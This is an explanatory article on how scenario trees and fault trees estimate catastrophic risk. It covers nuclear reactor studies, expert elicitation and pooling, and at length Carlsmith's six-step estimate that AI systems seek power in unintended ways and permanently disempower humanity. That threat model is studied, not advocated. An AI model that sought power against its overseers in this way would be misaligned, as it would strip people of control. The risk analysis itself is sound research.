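# How far scenario-tree estimates of catastrophic risk depend on expert probabilities

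## What a scenario tree is and how it yields a probability

A scenario tree is a diagram that splits a possible disaster into successive steps, each with one branch for "happens" and one for "does not happen". Analysts use such trees to estimate the probability of events too rare to count, such as a reactor meltdown or a loss of human control over artificial intelligence. The disaster is called the top event. Each step has a branch probability, which is the probability that the step happens given that all earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the branch probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path.

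The practice of building scenario trees comes from engineering, where it is called probabilistic risk assessment. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), the US nuclear regulator's own history of the method, gives the three questions the field uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. A scenario tree deals with the first two, and the second is harder to answer. For a disaster that has never happened, some and often all of the branch probabilities are experts' judgements. Anyone using the final percentage therefore needs to know how much of it rests on those judgements and how much on evidence.

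The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced models using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the Code does not define this phrase, and finds no consensus among specialists on what it should mean. California's SB 53 and the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit also leave the details of method open. A scenario tree is therefore one method developers could use, but no rule obliges them to.

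### Forward from a cause, backward from a failure

An event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event. The analyst lists what has to work after that event to keep the damage small, and splits the path in two at each item. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975) uses the example of a burst pipe in a reactor's cooling circuit. After the break, the chain reaction must stop and emergency water must cool the core. Other equipment must remove radioactive material from the containment building's air and carry heat out of the building, and the building itself must stay intact. At each split, the upper branch represents success and the lower branch represents failure. Five splits make 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 paths, each representing a different accident.

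Many of those paths make no physical sense, and the analysts deleted them. For example, if the first injection of emergency water fails, the core melts whether or not the plant could have recirculated water later. In a version of the tree with injection and recirculation as separate steps, this reasoning cut 32 paths to 12. The analysts also used it to order the steps, putting failures that disable other equipment early so that later branches can reflect them.

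A fault tree runs the other way, from a failure down to its possible causes, which the analyst joins with two kinds of gate. An AND gate means that all the causes beneath it must occur, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. In the pressurised-water reactor, one of the two types that the 1975 analysts examined, carrying heat out of the containment took two systems working together, so an OR gate joins their failures. If a plant needed only one of two pumps, an AND gate would join the pumps' failures. The usual manual for building fault trees is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* of 1981, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) described as the leading technical source on the method.

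Few records existed of a whole safety function failing, so the engineers used fault trees, which trace a failure to individual parts, to work out a probability for each branch of the event tree.

Their project, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), was the first large application of either technique. Bartel traces the idea to 1953, when the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford works, which made plutonium for weapons, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, examining each one separately and then combining the results. Eight months later the company realised that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's subjects. Fault trees reached the nuclear industry in the 1960s from the Minuteman missile programme. In 1972 the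 Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead a new attempt with a team that grew to more than fifty. Rasmussen warned at the outset that the data might be too sparse for accurate results, and a review panel later judged that the study had considerably understated its uncertainties.

### Steps that must all happen

An outcome is conjunctive if it needs every one of its steps. The rule for computing its probability follows from the definition of conditional probability. For two events A and B, where the probability of A is above zero,

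$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}, \quad \text{so} \quad P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \cdot P(B \mid A).$$

Now treat "A and B" as a single event and add a third step, C:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A \text{ and } B) \cdot P(C \mid A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \cdot P(B \mid A) \cdot P(C \mid A \text{ and } B).$$

The same method extends to any number of steps. This is the chain rule, and it is exact. Each step's probability must be conditional on all the steps before it, but the steps need not be independent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise noted that drawing a tree does not assume independence, as long as the analyst defines the dependencies properly. Mathematically, the steps can go in any order, since P(A)·P(B|A) equals P(B)·P(A|B). In practice, people choose the order that makes the conditional questions easiest to answer.

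The calculation goes wrong if someone judges a factor without considering the earlier events on its path. In the pressurised-water reactor, one control system started both the equipment that cleaned the containment air and the equipment that removed the heat, so the probability that heat removal would fail depended on whether the cleaning had worked. If the cleaning had worked, the start signal must have arrived, and the analysts left signal failure out of that probability. If the cleaning had failed, a missing signal may have been the reason, so they had to include it.

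In a hypothetical case, the signal fails once in 1,000 accidents, and each set of equipment independently fails once in 1,000. Each function then fails about twice in 1,000 accidents. But when cleaning fails, heat removal also fails about half the time, because the signal causes about half of the cleaning failures. The chain rule therefore gives a joint failure about once in 1,000 accidents, whereas multiplying the two functions' separate failure rates gives once in 250,000.

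### Routes of which any one is enough

A disjunctive outcome is one that any of several routes can bring about. For two routes the exact formula is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B),$$

where the subtraction removes the cases counted twice. If the routes exclude each other, the last term is zero and the probabilities simply add. For *n* routes with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, published estimates often use a shortcut:

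$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) \cdots (1 - p_n).$$

This version does assume that the routes are independent, so that learning one had stayed closed would not change the probabilities for the others. It therefore multiplies together the probabilities that each route stays closed. Without that assumption, the individual probabilities only set limits on the total, which is at least the probability of the most likely route and at most the sum of the probabilities of all the routes.

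Most real trees need both rules. Bartel illustrates the logic of fault trees with a final event that requires A and at least one of B and C. Suppose A has a probability of 10% and, given A, B has a probability of 20% and C 30%. If B and C are independent given A, at least one of them happens with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%, so the final event has a probability of 4.4%. If B and C exclude each other, the final probability is 5%. If B happens only when C does, it is 3%. The expert's three probabilities are the same in each case, so someone must also specify how B and C are related to calculate the result.

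### A six-step estimate of risk from power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies the chain rule to a catastrophe for which no engineering records exist. Joe Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that model the world well enough to represent the consequences of gaining power over humans. The worry is that such systems would seek power if their objectives were faulty, because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith divided this worry into six premises, with 2070 as the deadline, and gave each a credence (a subjective degree of confidence) conditional on the premises before it.

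| Premise | Credence | Probability of getting this far | Probability of stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52.0% | 13.0% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
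| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his credences. They show that the scenario fails at premise 1 or premise 3 in roughly two thirds of all cases, and almost never at premise 6.

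Carlsmith's reasoning about premise 4 illustrates how an expert should estimate a conditional probability. His 65% is the probability of a trillion-dollar failure given that people can build these systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to make than tempting unsafe ones. Carlsmith says these conditions raise the probability a lot, because they imply that developers are probably building systems that would misbehave and that some developers will be tempted to deploy them anyway. Someone who ignored the conditions and gave a lower, unconditional figure would get a smaller product, and the chain rule would no longer apply to it.

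In a note added to the report in May 2022, Carlsmith said his overall estimate had risen to above 10%. He gave no new credences for the separate premises, so the six published figures still multiply to 5.1%, a total he no longer holds. They remain useful as a worked example of the arithmetic, but they are not anyone's current estimate of the risk.

### Where the branch probabilities come from

Each of the six credences is an expert prior, meaning the probability, or distribution over probabilities, that an expert assigns to a branch before applying further evidence. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that new data can revise. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends this treatment for AI, where a developer might start from expert judgement about a step and revise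 it with the results of a test on a new model.

Analysts rely on such judgements for catastrophic risks because the catastrophe itself has rarely or never happened. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires, but counting is of very little use for an event that has not yet occurred. Fifty years without one are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any constant annual probability up to about 6%. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave the shortage of operating experience as its reason for building trees. Splitting a meltdown into steps helped because the steps involved pumps, valves and pipes, for which at least some data existed.

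Splitting the question into steps helps less in Carlsmith's case. His six premises are easier to argue about than the single conclusion, and evidence bears on some of them (for the first, he drew on expert opinion and several investigations of AI progress at Open Philanthropy). But none of the six has a history of past trials that would give a frequency. All six of his probabilities are therefore judgements, whereas the reactor engineers used judgement to fill gaps in a table of failure rates. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but this difference in the inputs affects how much trust the final number deserves.

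An expert prior can express two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance variation between trials. A fair die, for example, lands on six about one time in six, and studying the die further will not improve the forecast of the next throw. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The uncertainty about Premise 3 is largely epistemic, because how hard it is to build capable systems that do not seek power is mostly a fact about the technology, which more research could in principle establish. Touzet and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to persist in AI as long as developers keep fitting models to data, because nobody has a blueprint that explains what the parts of such a model do. Outside researchers' lack of access to the models adds to the uncertainty.

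Two experts can give the same percentage for different reasons. One may say 40% because the process in question succeeds four times in ten, and another because she gives equal weight to 10% and 70%, which average 40%. For a one-off step, both answers have the same effect on the product. But a few observations should change the second expert's estimate a lot and the first's hardly at all. The difference can also matter when the same gap in knowledge affects several steps of a tree, because the second expert must then treat the occurrence of one step as evidence about the next.

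## Choosing the steps and the routes to include

An analyst has to draw a tree before anyone can assign probabilities to its steps. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, warn that the structure is hard to change later. Changing an early step, for example, means asking the experts again about most of the later ones.

A tree's structure can affect the result more than the probabilities assigned to its steps. In Carlsmith's six-step tree, raising the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 50% raises the result from 5.1% to 6.4%. If the tree had omitted a second route to the same catastrophe, independent of the first and equally likely, adding it would raise the result from 5.1% to 10.0%.

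### The top event and the deadline

The analyst first chooses the event at the end of the tree. Carlsmith's tree ends in an existential catastrophe. The result would have been 5.4% if the tree had ended at humanity's permanent loss of power, and 13.5% if it had ended at trillion-dollar damage. People might call the probability of any of these events "the risk from power-seeking AI", so a percentage means little unless the analyst states the exact event.

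The estimate also needs a deadline. Carlsmith's 5.1% covers the 49 years from 2021 to 2070. Spread evenly, that would be about 0.11% a year, or 1% per decade. Carlsmith does not spread it evenly, because the systems have to exist first, but the conversion shows why it would be misleading to compare his figure directly with an estimate for the next twelve months.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure for choosing which steps and routes to include. Murray, Barrett and colleagues, who work with SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, developed the procedure on cyberattacks that use large language models. They measure harm in US dollars over one year, so their top event can take the form "damage above a given sum within a year". They first estimate the risk without language models, to separate out the risk that the models add. They note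 that no such baseline exists for loss of control over an AI system.

The right top event depends on who will use the answer. According to Jackson and colleagues, a regulator asking whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold needs a tree that is clear around that threshold, while someone choosing between safeguards needs one that shows accurately where each safeguard would interrupt the path to harm. The emerging view at the workshop was that one tree is unlikely to serve both purposes well.

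### Which scenarios to model

Most disasters have more possible routes than anyone can model. Murray and colleagues describe each cyberattack by its actor, its target and its vector (the type of attack). They suggest taking actors from a five-level scale, from amateur hackers to the most capable states. Targets would come from government lists of critical infrastructure, and vectors from a data set of real attempts to use AI in attacks. These three sources alone produce 560 combinations.

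They then reduce the number of scenarios by dropping unlikely combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets. They favour scenarios that have been common in the past, and those in which language models would help attackers most by adding skills, allowing more attacks or making a new kind of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check the selection.

This procedure is biased towards attacks that have already happened, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. It could miss an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program, which combines a new actor, target and vector. They think the bias may be acceptable because they look only twelve months ahead, and novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk over that period. This argument is weaker over longer periods and would not justify the same bias in a tree that runs to 2070.

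Covering several scenarios also matters for deciding what to do. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one disaster can make another more likely. Restricting advanced AI models to governments and trusted companies may keep them from criminals, but it may also concentrate power. An analyst whose only tree was about criminals would count the benefit of the restriction and miss the added risk.

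### Splitting a scenario into steps

Murray and colleagues begin with three quantities: how often someone sets the scenario in motion, how likely the whole sequence is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. For deliberate attacks they split the frequency again, into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. Expected annual damage is then

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

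Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a new AI model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $64 million a year. Because the factors are separate, the analyst can see that the extra attempts contributed more to the increase than the higher success rate did.

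The analyst breaks down the probability of success in the most detail, working backwards from the harmful event, as in a fault tree, and asking what it requires. If an attacker could get into a computer system either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, an OR gate joins the two methods. Murray and colleagues keep splitting until an expert could estimate each step and the steps capture every way AI might make a difference. They avoid steps whose outcome would change the attacker's path, because these introduce dependencies.

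They also leave out any step that the disaster does not need. Covering their tracks may help thieves, but if the theft works without it, including that step at 50% would wrongly halve the estimate. For the same reason, they avoid counting the same failure twice. Suppose monitoring stops 30% of intrusions, and the analyst subtracts those cases both at the break-in and at the theft of data. The estimated share of attacks that get through would then be 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, when the true figure is 70%.

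Premise 3 in Carlsmith's tree is not strictly necessary for a catastrophe. It requires safe systems to be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, but a careless developer might deploy a dangerous system even if a safe one were no harder to build. The tree would need a separate branch for catastrophes that happen without premise 3 being true.

### When to stop splitting

Small steps let an expert answer a narrow question without weighing several considerations at once, and they let the analyst see which step a safeguard would block. They are also easier to match to the benchmarks developers use to test AI models, since most benchmarks measure narrow skills.

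But splitting a step into parts also forces the analyst to specify how it happens. An expert asked whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such attempts work, whatever the method. If the expert is instead asked about particular methods, the estimate covers only the methods listed. Murray and colleagues add that experts estimating separate parts may each picture a different attack, so the combined number describes no attack that could occur. They therefore stop splitting a step when choosing its parts would introduce more error than estimating it directly. This is usually the case when there are data on how often the step succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

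Detail also takes up experts' time. A single model often has tens of quantities, and the experts have to estimate most of them at about five levels of AI capability. This can take up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues say they had to give up some breadth to get the detail that credible estimates needed. Their method does not yet produce a figure for total risk.

Participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that such detail is worthwhile when data are sparse. Jackson and colleagues report their concern that a finely divided tree can look more accurate than it is, even though its result changes greatly with poorly grounded assumptions. The number of possible dependencies also grows quickly, from ten pairs among five quantities to forty-five among ten. The participants saw a case for coarser models that aim only for the right order of magnitude.

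Splitting an accident into smaller steps led the reactor engineers to parts with failure records. An analyst of AI risk should check whether the smaller questions also have better evidence than the larger one. If they don't, splitting further adds more judgements without making any of them more reliable.

### Routes missing from the tree

A tree for one scenario gives a lower bound on the total risk, provided its branch probabilities are right, because adding another route can never make the disaster less likely. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods amount to lower bounds for this reason. Analysts can use such a figure to find which of the modelled routes matters most, but not to show that a system is safe, since the danger may lie in a route nobody modelled. There is no agreed test for when a set of scenarios is complete enough.

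One remedy is a leak term, a probability that the analyst adds for routes the model does not describe. If the routes are independent and the leak term is λ,

$$P(\text{top event}) = 1 - (1 - \lambda)(1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) \cdots (1 - p_n).$$

With two modelled routes at 10% and 20%, the total is 28%, or 31.6% with a 5% leak term for unmodelled routes. The same leak matters far more in a tree that otherwise gives 0.1%, raising the result to 5.1%. Murray and colleagues recognise the importance of the leak term and do not claim to have found every route, but they set it to zero for simplicity, so their results make no allowance for routes they missed.

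Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave figures that imply a substantial leak. His own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, but he put the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI, by any route, at about 35–40%. If the other routes are independent of Carlsmith's, the leak term is roughly 7% to 14%.

Guessing a leak term is hard because people tend to forget what a diagram leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a tree of reasons why a car fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches. Some saw a version with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the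 named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

Someone who noticed that branches were missing would move their share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report how far short of this people fell. The expected shares below come from people who saw the full tree (93 ordinary participants for the first two rows and 13 mechanics for the last).

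| Participants | Branches removed | Expected share for "other" | Share they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 ordinary participants | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 ordinary participants | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Participants gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first row, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", whereas ordinary participants with the same branches removed moved 16%. Still, the groups were small, and even the mechanics missed more than half of the missing share. In a second study, people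 who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined why people underestimate the probability of causes left off a fault tree. The main problem was availability. People judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and unlisted causes come to mind less easily. Uncertainty about which category a cause belonged to added to the error. Russo and Kolzow found no sign that participants trusted the experimenters to have listed everything important. These results suggest that a blank line marked "other" is a weak safeguard against omissions. Asking people who have not seen the tree to list their own routes to the disaster would probably reveal more.

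How the analyst divides the listed causes also matters. *Fault Trees* also reports that people gave a branch more importance when it appeared as two separate branches. One explanation, from *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, is that people start by giving every listed category an equal share (25% each for four categories, about 14% each for seven) and then adjust too little. A later replication of related work, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected. The experiments concern competing explanations and do not show that the same bias affects a sequence of conditional steps, but they give reason to be careful with any tree that asks experts to divide probability among several routes.

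### Whether catastrophe or survival needs many conditions

Some critics of Carlsmith's report think it breaks the wrong outcome into steps. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk by 2070 was at least 5%, but thought that figure much too low. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at about the human level or above.) In his view, survival is the outcome with many requirements. People must solve the technical problem of making AI pursue the right aims, the organisations that build it must handle it safely, and the world must find a way to deploy it without someone causing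 a catastrophe.

The direction makes a large difference if the analyst puts the same numbers into both trees. Take five necessary conditions, each with an 80% probability given the ones before:

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

The risk is 33% if catastrophe requires all five steps, but 67% if survival requires all five, because 33% is then the chance of safety.

The chain rule works in either direction. A person with consistent beliefs would reach the same risk both ways, but with different numbers. Five steps towards catastrophe would each need a probability of about 92% to give a risk of 67%. Lifland accepts that Carlsmith's framing should work in principle, but he worries that it leads people to ask whether a particular AI system will take power, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. He compares this to a board game, in which good players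 look for positions from which they are likely to win. He also thinks people are reluctant to give the very high probabilities that Carlsmith's framing might require.

Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future would be too broad. The future could fall short of that for reasons outside the subject of his report: people could misuse AI systems that work as intended, a disaster unrelated to AI could occur, or the world could turn out mediocre without any obvious catastrophe. But he agreed that avoiding catastrophe requires a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity, and that the report could have made this clearer. Lifland answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal. That seems right, and it narrows the dispute, since both sides can keep Carlsmith's top event and still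 disagree about what preventing it requires.

An analyst can choose between the framings by asking, for each condition, what would happen if it alone failed. If nobody can build the systems in premise 1, those systems cannot cause a catastrophe, so that premise belongs in a chain leading to catastrophe. Safe behaviour by every developer is different, because one developer's failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying a system that causes a trillion-dollar failure, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

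Carlsmith's premise 4 already has this form, since it says that *some* deployed systems seek power in unintended ways. His credence there also happens to be 65%. An expert who pictured only one of the ten developers would answer 10%, and the six-step product would fall from 5.1% to 0.8%. For a catastrophe, premise 5 then requires the failure to grow until humanity loses power, and people might stop it first.

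Merging premises helps to show how much of the disagreement comes from framing. Carlsmith's six credences can be combined into three: 65% that the systems become possible, 21% that they are then built, deployed and do trillion-dollar damage by seeking power, and 38% that this ends in existential catastrophe. The product is still 5.1%. Anyone who accepts the six credences but finds the 21% too low holds inconsistent beliefs, because the 21% follows from those credences.

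In a three-step version, Soares gave 85% to the systems becoming possible, 95% to a premise like Carlsmith's third, and 95% to catastrophe after that. These multiply to about 77%, even though the chain runs towards catastrophe. Lifland's 30% comes from Carlsmith's six premises, which run in the same direction. Both critics therefore reach much higher estimates than Carlsmith without reversing the tree, and most of their disagreement with him appears in the branch probabilities.

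## Asking experts for branch probabilities and combining their answers

No table of past cases can settle the disagreement between Carlsmith and his critics, so an analyst asks several experts for each branch probability and then pools their answers, combining them into one probability or distribution. The wording of the questions, the curve the analyst fits to each answer and the pooling rule all affect the result. Changing only the pooling rule can change the result by a factor of ten.

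### Wording the question

A branch probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so the question has to say so. For premise 4 of Carlsmith's tree, an analyst could ask:

> Suppose that before 2070 people can affordably build AI systems of this kind, have strong incentives to do so, and find it much harder to build systems that would not seek power than attractive ones that would. What is the probability that, by 2070, some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage?

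*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's method to nine types of cyberattack but used a shorter condition, asking experts to assume only that the previous step of the attack had succeeded. If an attack that fails at one step never reaches the next, success at step 3 implies success at steps 1 and 2. Experts therefore don't need a long list of assumptions, but the shorter condition works only if they understand that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

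Experts' probabilities also depend on how they interpret the terms in the question. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) published the answers that a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, gave to his six premises. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because the report's term "strategic awareness" could mean two things. The group put the chance that the systems in premise 1 become possible by 2070 at 80%, but the chance of artificial general intelligence by the same date at only 40%. The two thresholds differ, but Carlsmith doubts that they differ enough to explain such a gap.

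### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI's experts answered using a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government, and its developers later refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps. Each expert first studies the questions and answers them alone. The experts then see how their answers compare with everyone else's and discuss the differences with a facilitator. The discussion exposes different readings of a question and lets the experts share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

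Under the protocol, an expert estimates a quantity, such as the number of attacks in a year, by giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the two bounds. The bounds come first so that the expert thinks about extreme cases before settling on a best guess. If an expert is 70% sure on each of ten similar questions, their bounds should contain the true value in about seven of them.

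For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question because people find it difficult to say how confident they are in a degree of belief. Murray and colleagues kept it for the steps of a cyberattack, which seems reasonable because attacks recur and each step has a success rate that the bounds either contain or miss. Carlsmith's premises are different because each will turn out true or false only once. Nobody could ever check a claim to be 70% sure that the probability of Premise 3 lies between 30% and 50%.

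Hemming and colleagues also advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. They recommend holding back background data until after the first round, because experts tend to stay close to any number they have already seen.

### Fitting a curve to an answer

To carry an expert's uncertainty into the final result, the analyst needs a full distribution, and IDEA was not built to supply one. Hemming and colleagues leave open whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode (the single most likely value), and they note that nobody has yet developed a standard, tested way to fit distributions to the answers. Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as a mode, citing research that experts tend to report this value, and fit a Beta distribution to it. The Beta distribution is a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Two parameters, *a* and *b*, set the curve's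 shape, and its height at a probability *p* is proportional to

$$p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{\,b-1}.$$

Suppose an expert gives a step a best guess of 40%, a lowest plausible value of 20%, a highest of 60%, and 85% confidence in those bounds. The curve peaks at (*a* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 2). Writing *k* for *a* + *b* − 2, a peak at 0.4 requires

$$a = 1 + 0.4k, \qquad b = 1 + 0.6k.$$

Only *k* remains to be found, and a larger *k* makes the curve narrower. With *k* = 5 the curve is Beta(3, 4), which is too wide because only 72% of its area lies between 0.2 and 0.6. With *k* = 10 it is Beta(5, 7), which has 85% of its area in that range and so matches the expert's answer. Of the remaining 15%, 5% lies below 0.2 and 10% above 0.6. The expert did not specify that split, which comes from the choice of curve.

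The mean of Beta(5, 7) is *a*/(*a* + *b*) = 5/12, or 41.7%, slightly above the best guess of 40%. If this gap occurred at each of six steps, it would raise their product by 28%. The gap is much larger for unlikely steps. An expert with a best guess of 5% and the same *k* of 10 gets the curve Beta(1.5, 10.5), whose mean is 12.5%. Treating "5%" as the mode rather than the mean therefore makes the branch's average probability two and a half times as high. The analyst should tell the experts whether the calculation treats their best guess as a mode or a mean, and show them the fitted curve before using it.

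For quantities that can exceed 1, such as damage in dollars, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution. This is a Beta distribution rescaled to run from a minimum to a maximum, with a mean of (minimum + 4 × mode + maximum) / 6.

### Nine experts on one kind of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues applied this procedure to ransomware attacks on small businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model had ten quantities to estimate, each at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to give 50 best guesses with bounds and reasons, then revise them after an online discussion. The levels corresponded to tasks of increasing difficulty from two tests of AI hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench.

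Murray and colleagues had no true values to compare the answers against, so they checked whether experts were less certain when their answers differed more from the group's. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's intervals and the distance of the best guesses from the group's mean. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two always rise together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert near 0.08 was about as sure of an unusual answer as of a conventional one. This could be a fault, but the correlation is little guide to accuracy, because an expert who knows something the others don't would show the same pattern, and all nine could be wrong together.

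Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value one third of the baseline for attackers without AI, which would mean that AI made attackers less effective. Another gave identical estimates at all five levels of capability. Across the panel, experts differed much more about quantities (the number of attackers, the damage per attack) than about probabilities, and their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the AI tasks got harder. Part of the contrast arises because a probability cannot exceed 1.

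### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI's nine cyber models required thousands of estimates in total, far more than nine volunteers could supply. Murray and colleagues therefore used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts, giving it descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and asking it to answer as each one. They then compared its estimates for the ransomware model with the human ones.

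The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and differed by at most 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. The total increase in risk from AI was also lower than in the human version, in places by more than a factor of ten. The gap could grow this large because the estimates are multiplied together. If two quantities are each 70% lower than the human estimates, the product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the human figure, even if every probability matches exactly. Close agreement on the branch probabilities is therefore weak evidence of agreement on expected damage.

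The simulated experts also agreed more than the humans did. Five personas played by one model share its training and probably many of its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Their estimates sometimes fell when the AI in question became capable of harder tasks, which makes no sense if those tasks really are harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may reflect the difficulty of the tasks more accurately than their own ranking does.

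Language models have since become better forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems now probably match superforecasters on a standard set of questions, and that one ranks above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that a fair test would give people and machines the same questions at the same time with the same information. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. Either way, skill at questions that resolve soon does not show that a model can estimate how many more criminals would attempt ransomware with better AI.

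### Weighting experts by their record

The simplest way to combine experts' answers is to weight them equally. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, published in 1991, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. Calleo (2026) describes the procedure in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. For each seed question, the expert usually gives three values, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

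The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, fit it at least as poorly. With 20 seed questions, an expert with one true value in each outer range and nine in each inner range scores 1. An expert with three in each outer range and seven in each inner one scores about 0.10, and an expert with five in every range scores about 0.0001. An information score then rewards narrow intervals. The weight of expert *e* is

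$$w_e \propto \text{calibration}_e \times \text{information}_e,$$

and falls to zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast itself scores best on the seed questions.

The weights can be extremely unequal. Those of the last two experts in the example would differ by a factor of more than 700 before counting information. Poor calibration scores are also common. Calleo recalculated 45 published studies and found that 75.1% of their 453 experts scored below 0.05.

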